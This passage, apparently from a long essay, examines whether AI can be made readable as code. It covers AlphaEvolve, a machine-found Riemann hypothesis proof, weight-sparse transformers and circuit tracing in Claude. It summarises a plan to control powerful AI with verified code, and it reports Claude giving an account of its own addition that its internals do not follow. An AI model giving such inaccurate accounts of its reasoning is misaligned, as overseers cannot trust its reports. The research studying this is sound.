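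MIPS also failed to extract a rule for computing the largest number seen so far, although the network it found for this task had only one hidden activation. Two neurons in ARC's 432-weight network track the same quantity, and ARC's researchers worked out by hand how they do it.

The computation MIPS needs also grows quickly with the number of bits. To decide which bits the clusters represent, MIPS tries every possible assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits give four clusters and 24 possible assignments, while four bits give 16 clusters and about 21 trillion. Michaud and colleagues call their work a modest first attempt and leave larger networks for future work.

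### Having a language model propose the code

A different approach searches for readable code from the start, which avoids the problem of extraction. Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes candidate programs and another program scores them. Language models often make things up, so FunSearch keeps only the programs that score well and builds further attempts on them.

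FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. Each point has a fixed number of coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if their values in every coordinate are all the same or all different. In two dimensions there are nine points, and a cap set can contain at most four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Taking all the points without a 2 gives a cap set in any number of dimensions, but usually not the largest. In eight dimensions it gives 256 of the 6,561 points, but mathematicians had found a cap set of 496.

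People wrote most of the program that FunSearch used for this. The program gives every point a priority, goes through the points in order from highest priority to lowest, and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities, and FunSearch scored each function by the size of the cap set it produced. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that one of these functions produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Anyone can check this without trusting the language model. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer only has to confirm for each of the 130,816 pairs that the third point is not in the set.

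A list of 512 points would have proved the result just as well, but a short program can also show how the set is organised. When Google DeepMind's researchers read some of the high-scoring programs, they noticed symmetries that gave them a new way to state the problem, which led to better results.

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, works on whole files of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop. A user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores programs. The system then repeats the following steps:

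1. It picks an earlier program to improve, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system applies the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It stores the program in a database that later rounds draw on.

FunSearch typically needed millions of proposals from its language model to develop 10 to 20 lines of code, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can develop hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs, not only the best ones, because a weaker program may contain an idea that becomes useful later. Users can also have a language model grade the programs for simplicity, which ordinary training does not reward, and add the grade to each program's score.

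Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on work from 1969 requires.

The code behind the multiplication result is less illuminating than the result. AlphaEvolve found the method that uses 48 multiplications indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. Its changes included adding random noise in several places and a limit that rises and falls in cycles. A programmer can follow each change, but reading them doesn't reveal why together they lead to 48 multiplications and not 49.

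### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a better test of the coding argument than a cap set program, because it has to handle the new jobs that keep arriving at Google's data centres. A cap set program builds one object and never has to handle an unfamiliar case.

Software called Borg assigns the jobs to machines. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the rule tackles the problem of stranded resources. If a machine has run out of memory but still has ten idle processors, no job that needs memory can use them. A good rule must avoid using up one resource much faster than the other. AlphaEvolve looked for a rule that does this well for the jobs Google runs.

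Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It calls the rule simple and says that, because the rule is readable code, people can interpret it, find faults in it, predict what it will do and install it easily. If the announcement is right, a largely automatic search produced a rule that handles cases nobody has seen before and is still transparent.

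The case also supports premise 3, unlike Stockfish, whose developers replaced readable code with a stronger network. According to Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, a summary of an interview with a DeepMind research leader, engineers prefer readable code to a black-box network even if the code performs slightly worse. This is probably because a bad scheduling decision can disrupt services and somebody has to find the cause quickly, while a chess engine that misjudges a position just loses a game. The remark about engineers comes from a company that sells this kind of system, so it shouldn't carry too much weight.

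The other half of premise 3, that the result no longer counts as AI, also fits fairly well. People call AlphaEvolve AI, but the rule it produced runs without a language model once installed, and few people would call that rule AI.

Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release of AlphaEvolve to Google's cloud customers, and according to an update to their post, it became generally available in July 2026. The website Live in the Future reports that it has helped to cut errors in DNA sequencing by 30% and errors in quantum circuits by a factor of ten. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a paper from May 2026, applies it to computing on encrypted data.

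These searches depend on people more than the loop suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting how the system scored its attempts. Similarly, the people who prepared the Broward data determined part of the rule before CORELS ran.

### An opaque search can find a transparent rule

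An opaque search can produce a readable result. Nobody can fully explain how the language model in AlphaEvolve comes up with its proposals, but an engineer who wants to know how Borg will treat a job only needs to read the rule that AlphaEvolve found.

A readable learning procedure can also produce an unreadable result. Gradient descent is a short procedure that any programmer can read, but it produces networks that nobody can read. With CORELS, both the algorithm and the rule lists it produces are readable. In the coding argument, opacity is a single property of "AI", which leaves out these combinations.

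A defender can reply that the opacity has only moved, because people who once needed an opaque network to do the task now need an opaque language model to write the program for it. That is true, so AlphaEvolve gives no reason to think language models themselves can become transparent. But moving the opacity makes a large difference to the person who relies on the scheduling rule. If engineers really couldn't have found the rule themselves, it even counts against the empirical version of the coding argument. But they may just not have tried long enough, since a person could in principle have written a rule this simple.

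The stronger reply is that for tasks such as recognising images, where premise 1 is most plausible, a search for programs may just find programs that learn. Novikov and colleagues illustrate their system with an image classifier, and in this example the language model improves the code that builds and trains a neural network. Anyone can see from the code that the new version has more layers, but the rule for telling one picture from another is still in the weights that the code produces.

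Novikov and colleagues also limit the method to problems where a computer can score the answers. That suits mathematics and scheduling but rules out tasks where someone has to run an experiment by hand to judge an answer.

### Extracting code and proving it safe

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a plan for controlling very powerful AI on this separation between search and result. They would use neural networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, but would generally not deploy the networks. Instead, an AI system would write the algorithm as ordinary code, or a mechanistic interpretability tool would extract it from the network. The code would come with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated requirement, and hardware would not run code without such a proof.

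The plan is attractive because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A small, trusted program can check each step, so the system that wrote the proof doesn't have to be intelligible or even honest. However intelligent it is, it can't prove a false statement. Tegmark, who also worked on MIPS, could point to the binary adder as a small example. A network discovered the method, MIPS turned it into code, and Dafny verified a proof about it, though people had to write the Dafny version themselves.

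That example is tiny. The largest network that Michaud and colleagues needed for any of their tasks had 81 hidden activations, and MIPS could not extract the rule from it. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, which is why they want to replace them with code. But extracting the code requires understanding those same inner workings. If Sutton is right about how complex the world is, the program would also be enormous, and might be no easier to understand than Cyc's millions of hand-written statements.

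Even if a network's learned algorithm were successfully extracted as code, people would still have to decide what to prove about it. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is fairly easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A requirement not to drive humanity extinct is much harder to specify, because it refers to people and the physical world. They want humans, with help from AI, to keep control of writing the requirements.

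*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects earlier doubts about such guarantees. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that any proof about a real system assumes something about physics, and might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. The paper also includes a prediction that proving anything non-trivial about AI systems will most likely be impossible once they become extremely complex.

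That prediction now looks too pessimistic about proofs, because AI systems have become far better at finding them since 2020. The plan's remaining obstacles are extracting a program from a large network and stating what the program should do. The plan already looks workable for narrow components such as schedulers and adders, where the program is short and the requirement is clear.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had read

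On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from basic axioms. The next day the organisation that develops Lean said it had full confidence in the proof. Other checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted it.

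The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, said that no human being understood the proof, though he called it exceedingly likely to be correct. Alpöge had guided the overall approach, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Reading the proof once, at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, would take about 24 working years.

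For a proof like this, checkable, readable and surveyable mean different things. A computer could check all of it within days. A person who knows Lean could read any single step and confirm that it follows from earlier ones. But the proof wasn't surveyable, because nobody could grasp millions of lines as a whole.

Much of that length was unnecessary. Alpöge said that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Volunteers tried to shorten it by deleting everything that the final theorem didn't use. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, from a Chinese technology site, reports that this removed only about 8%, and that the shortened version never ran. The final theorem used nearly all of the code, even if a better proof could have done without it.

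On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines, also written by Claude. They had replaced each defined term with its definition, which produced one long proof where they could see steps repeated across files. They simplified that proof, found new arguments for some parts, and put it back into compact form. Reading 76,000 lines at the same pace of ten seconds a line would take about five weeks, but that is too fast to understand difficult mathematics.

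They published a second version meant to be easier to read. It is about 300,000 lines long, four times the length of the compact one, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Making a proof clearer can therefore mean making it longer.

Mathematicians have begun to work out the ideas. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had explained the basic argument in 15 steps by about the start of December. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by a great deal but can't be very large, and to use the conflict between these requirements. Two other projects had produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages in ordinary mathematical language. AI systems did much of the writing, and nobody had yet independently reviewed either account in full. A 15-step outline is surveyable,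 but it can't replace the proof because it leaves out the difficult details.

A proof is not a rule for handling new inputs, so this case bears on the coding argument only indirectly. It doesn't contradict premise 2, which says that people who understand a rule can write it as code, because the proof is code that people had before they understood it. But the coding argument gets much of its appeal from the reverse assumption, that once something is ordinary code, people understand how it works. Premise 3 relies on this assumption when it sets code apart from AI. If somebody extracted a language model's rule as 17 million lines of Python, each of them clear, the model would satisfy the demand for code but could still be opaque, because nobody could use the rule to predict what the model would do.

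The 17-million-line version also shows that the first solution a search finds can be much more complicated than necessary. Alpöge and Claude needed a proof that Lean would accept, and a proof's length doesn't affect whether Lean accepts it. A separate effort to shorten the proof removed more than 99% of the lines in five days.

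## Weight-sparse transformers: training a network to be easier to read

Ordinary training, like Lean's check of a proof, does not measure whether anyone can read the result. If that is why networks are opaque, training that favours simple connections should produce networks that do the same task but are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training language models with most of their weights held at zero.

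### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from almost every neuron in the layer before and sends output to almost every neuron in the layer after. Understanding what one neuron does may require tracing thousands of connections, and because of superposition, the neurons at the other end often have no single meaning either.

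Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how superposition arises. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into a smaller number of activations $h$, then recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights, $W^T$ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants.

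Suppose the features are three topics that a text might be about (cooking, football and tax), and the network has only two neurons to store them. Each topic gets a direction in the plane. If the topics matter equally and rarely occur together, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, for example with cooking at (1, 0), football at (−0.5, 0.87) and tax at (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores a text by adding up the directions of its topics. To read a topic back, it multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that topic's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. With $b$ at zero, this gives:

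| Topics in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Totals for cooking, football, tax | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cooking and football | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The network recovers a single topic perfectly, because the interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. It recovers two topics together at half strength, and if a text covers all three, the directions cancel and it recovers nothing. When few texts cover more than one topic, the network loses little and can store a third topic. In an experiment with five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network stored only the two most important features if all five were always present. It stored more of them, with interference,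 when they were rare.

A researcher who studied neuron 1 would see its activation rise for cooking and fall for both football and tax, and could not give it a sensible name. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, but they said it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. Superposition may be less of an obstacle than many researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that many neurons in ordinary language models are as good a starting point for tracing compact circuits as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are tools for undoing superposition.

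### Forcing most weights to zero

If a dense network imitates a larger, sparser one, researchers can try to train the larger one directly. Gao and colleagues did this with transformers that learned to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two weights, for example, they would keep 0.8 and −0.6 from a table containing 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.6. They lowered the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

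A weight of zero is the same as no connection. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections. With so few connections, training favours keeping a concept in one place.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch. A node is a neuron or one of the other single numbers that the layers read and write. They kept the weights fixed and trained only the switches, penalising both wrong answers and the number of nodes still on. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data, so it carries no information about the input. The nodes still on at the end of this process, called pruning, are the circuit. The method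 doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit, and Gao and colleagues removed some leftover nodes by hand.

### How the network closes a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to an opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
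2. An attention layer further on compares a signal from the current position, called a query, with a signal from each earlier position, called a key. It copies information mainly from the positions where the two match. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the information to copy, so the type of the opening mark reaches the end of the text.
3. If the copied number is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

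A programmer could write this rule in a few lines, as stated in premise 2. The circuit does the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model switched off, and the model does badly without the circuit.

The circuit is not completely separate from the rest of the network. Its four main components have 41 connections in all, and this task uses nine of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

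### Predicting a mistake from the circuit

In a harder task, the model has to work out whether to close one bracket or two, because a Python list can contain other lists. In the circuit that Gao and colleagues found, one part detects opening brackets, an attention layer averages this signal over the whole text so far, and a later layer checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

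Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens (words or pieces of code) but 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket over 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting a comment with unmatched brackets before a simple list. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

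For this one small behaviour, the network is transparent in the coding argument's sense. People stated the rule and used it to predict the model's output on unfamiliar inputs, including where it would fail. They could not have predicted those failures from knowing only that the model usually closes brackets correctly.

The researchers only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. They had chosen all three because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

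### Smaller circuits and a larger bill

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

Setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the same number of connections can go in more places. So the trade-off between capability and readability becomes less severe as models grow, at least over the range the researchers tried. They could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in GPT-3, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed scaling past that point as a challenge in November 2026.

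The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better training could reduce this, since many neurons in the current models end up doing nothing. The rest of the inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form blocks. On one widely used chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while all the others together perform about 60 trillion. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for its wiring. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, and that training a leading model this way is not feasible.

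### Whether the circuits show what the model does

A small circuit is useful only if the model works that way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeats the experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, but pruning sometimes found circuits for things the model did not do. In one test, Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that would perform a nonsensical task, following a clause about a man with "is" and a clause about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

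Another task used sentences in which one person urges another, and the next word has to be "him" or "her" to match the person named first. The two people were always of opposite sexes in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Pruning often found circuits that failed almost every time when both people were of the same sex, as this shortcut would. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so using such a circuit to predict the model's answers would give the wrong result in most of them.

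Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training is at fault. Part of the problem may be that Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. With averages, though, even choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. This criticism applies less to the bracket result, because Gao and colleagues checked their predictions on the whole model.

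Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined one weight at a time without pruning the model. They set each weight to zero and noted where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rules passed for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled in OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Those two models differ in more than sparsity. In a closer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%.

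These results suggest that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, though most of the nonzero weights still failed the test. The test is also fairly lenient, since a rule only has to specify when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Carrying the method over to dense models

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They paired a sparse model with a four-layer dense one and added "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every stage. They trained the sparse model so that a mixture of the two, with some layers from each, would give the same predictions as the dense model alone.

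They then gave both models code with an opening double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the activation that records the type of mark to its value for a single mark. When a bridge carried this change to the dense model, that model became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

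Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model instead of training a separate sparse one. They take a table of its weights $W$ and look for two sparse tables whose product is close to it, $W \approx AB$. The two tables define a set of intermediate units, each reading from a few places and writing to a few others. Researchers can then search these units for circuits.

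Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 of the main weight tables in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, then adjusted the values that were not zero. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights, and producing it took less than 1% as much text. But about a third of the weights in those tables remained, compared with one in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models. In a larger model with 27 billion weights, they replaced only one table. They also warn that the units are not always independent and do not always have a single meaning.

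### Other ways to build readability in

Researchers can also limit the number of neurons active at once rather than the number of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer were active for any token. To measure readability, they had another language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active in new texts. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well. Chance would give 50%.

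The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the more readable sparse model took eight times as many. Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer to reproduce one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the dense version mixed about 150 neurons from the sparse one. The two layers do nearly the same computation, so most of the difference in readability comes from how they distribute it across neurons.

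Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, start from an algorithm that people already understand, the wavelet scattering transform, and use it to study the classification of textures, such as materials in photographs. The algorithm moves small ripple-shaped filters of various widths and directions across a picture, measures how strongly each one responds, and averages the results. Cloth with fine vertical threads, for example, produces a strong response from narrow vertical filters. The algorithm then applies the filters again to the responses.

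Zhang and colleagues set a network's starting weights so that it carries out this method exactly, which gives every weight a known purpose. They then train it on real pictures, with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights $\Theta_0$:

$$\lambda\,\lVert\Theta-\Theta_0\rVert^2$$

Here $\Theta$ is the current weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the filters still looked like ripples. The penalty also has a statistical benefit. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, there is a limit on how much worse the network can do on new pictures than on its training pictures, and this limit is tighter the less the weights have changed. With very little training data, the network beat every alternative they tried, including the same network started from random weights. With more data, another design did better on the pictures that least resembled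 textures.

This is a modest example of the restricted construction that some people who replied to Byrnes recommended. But the method requires someone to first write an algorithm that does the task tolerably well, and nobody has one for tasks like conversation, where premise 1 is most plausible.

A readable network doesn't always have to perform worse. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) rewarded a network for producing regular patterns in its activations, which a second network was trained to recognise. Two networks trained to draw a butterfly, one with this reward and one without, produced nearly identical pictures, but the rewarded network's activations reflected the butterfly's structure better. On division modulo 97, the reward also cut the training needed to get new cases right by a factor of about 12. These tasks are tiny, though, and regular activations are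 not necessarily readable.

### Equal performance at unequal cost

The sparse model is good evidence that the training method causes part of the opacity, even allowing for Drori's doubts about pruning. If the task caused all of it, two networks that predict Python equally well should be equally hard to read. But the sparse model's circuits were much smaller, and people could use at least one of them to predict new mistakes.

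A defender of the coding argument can reply that sparse and dense models should be compared at equal computation, not equal performance. With the computation that a sparse model needs, engineers could train a far more capable dense one, and they would probably choose to, as Stockfish's developers chose the stronger network. That is a reason to expect leading systems to stay opaque for now. But opacity would then depend on how much computation sparse models need, and Yan and colleagues have shown that at least some can be obtained with much less.

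The defender's better reply is that the best-explained circuits do simple tasks, choosing between two quotation marks or counting brackets. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large even if everything went well, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also accept that such models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Sutton would expect this too, and a training method that removes unnecessary complexity would still leave whatever complexity the task requires.

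## Claude: how much of a large language model can be explained

Training a leading language model with sparse weights would cost far too much, so explaining one means starting from the tangled network that ordinary training produces. Anthropic has tried this with its own model, Claude, which can hold conversations and write poems. Nobody knows how to program those abilities by hand, so premise 1 fits Claude better than any of the earlier cases. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". For that research, Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024 that is much weaker than the company's current ones.

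### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition by separating the jobs that share a neuron. It receives a list of activations $x$ from one layer of the model, turns it into a much longer list of features $f$, and rebuilds the activations from those features. In its simplest form it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f$$

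and training adjusts its weights to lower

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second grows with the total strength of the features, so training favours describing each input with only a few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The toy network stored cooking, football and tax in two neurons. A good autoencoder would take in those two activations and return three features, one for each topic.

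Training doesn't name the features, so researchers read the texts in which a feature is most active and choose a label, which may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts how hopes for this method rose after 2023, when researchers found a feature for "God" in a model with 512 neurons, and fell over the next two years. On closer inspection, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Wentworth's warning about nodes labelled "tree" applies here too. Teams that mapped the same model got different features, and lie detectors built on the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers still use the method, though, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 described it as valuable.

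### Linking features into a graph

A list of active features also doesn't show how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. Its features read the activations at one layer and predict the outputs of the neurons in that layer and all later layers. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for a typical token.

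The researchers put these features in place of the model's neurons. The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt they added "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copied the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text takes from each earlier one, and held them fixed. The links between features then become simple products:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

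Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its link to the target. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and a link of weight 0.6 to a feature that makes the model write "Austin", it contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to that feature's input. The target's total input is the sum of all such contributions. An attribution graph shows the active features and links for one prompt.

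Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, and researchers sort them by hand into labelled groups.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin. To test the role of the Texas features in the model itself, the researchers suppressed them and switched on California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland.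 The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a phrase about Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have produced the capital of California.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Addition makes a stricter test because researchers can see how a feature responds to every pair of numbers below 100. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues found several paths working side by side. Simplified to two, they look like this:

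| Path | What its features detect | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the right answer. The size path stays approximate, and neither path carries a one from the units to the tens.

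The middle step, which detects a pair such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the features need such a step. Suppose a feature tried to detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its total input $p(a,b)$ is one amount that depends on $a$ plus another that depends on $b$, so

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

The feature should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left must be positive. At least one term on the right must then also be positive, so the feature will wrongly be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Earlier features therefore have to recognise particular combinations before later ones can represent the sum.

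The researchers tested the paths by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9, and the tens digit stayed correct. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph showed that the paths were separate, but it did not predict every result.

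Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same paths as before, with no carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and to do sums through a separate process. So a language model asked for its rule can give a clear, programmable one that it doesn't follow.

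The last-digit features also responded in text that wasn't explicitly about arithmetic. One responded in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It also responded in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which here gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The researchers could identify the part of the model that did the sum, but they left open how the model comes to use addition for a citation without being told to.

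### A rule that may really be a list

Ameisen and colleagues describe the addition features as heuristics, rough rules that each narrow down the answer. Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by examining individual neurons in language models. Ameisen and colleagues summarise that finding as a "bag of heuristics", in which no single part carries out a procedure for adding. Some parts respond to properties of the two numbers and others to properties of the result, some coarsely and some precisely.

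Kantamneni and Tegmark found more order in it. They started from how language models represent numbers and found waves consistent with the trigonometric algorithm from modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as rough and precise versions of the same method, but some don't fit, such as one for sums that start with 9. The two accounts may describe different aspects of one computation, much as the clock and the pizza did.

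A programmer could turn the simplified account of 36 + 59 into code that looks up the last digit, estimates the sum, and chooses the number closest to the estimate that ends in that digit. The code would be right whenever the estimate was off by less than 5, and otherwise it would tend to miss by 10. This rule is short, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at the estimate. In a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 features that were prominent in two-digit addition. Listing them with all their links would hardly be simpler than a table of all 10,000 sums.

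This complicates premise 2. If the heuristics are all there is, somebody who understood them completely could still write them as code, so the premise would be literally true. But the code would be a long list of overlapping entries that few people could hold in mind, and nobody would have written it that way to add numbers. Someone who kept looking for a neat procedure behind the list would never find one, and might conclude that the network was opaque when the list was only long. Cyc's hand-written statements raised the same problem, although its staff at least chose separate entries with names.

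Language models also use many heuristics at once outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues report that parallel mechanisms appeared in almost every prompt they studied. In one medical example, features for a pregnant woman's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication, and this led the model to suggest asking about her vision. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested a question suited to a gallbladder problem. But in a harder medical case, the model seemed to combine sound clinical steps with less sound ones.

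### What the graphs left out

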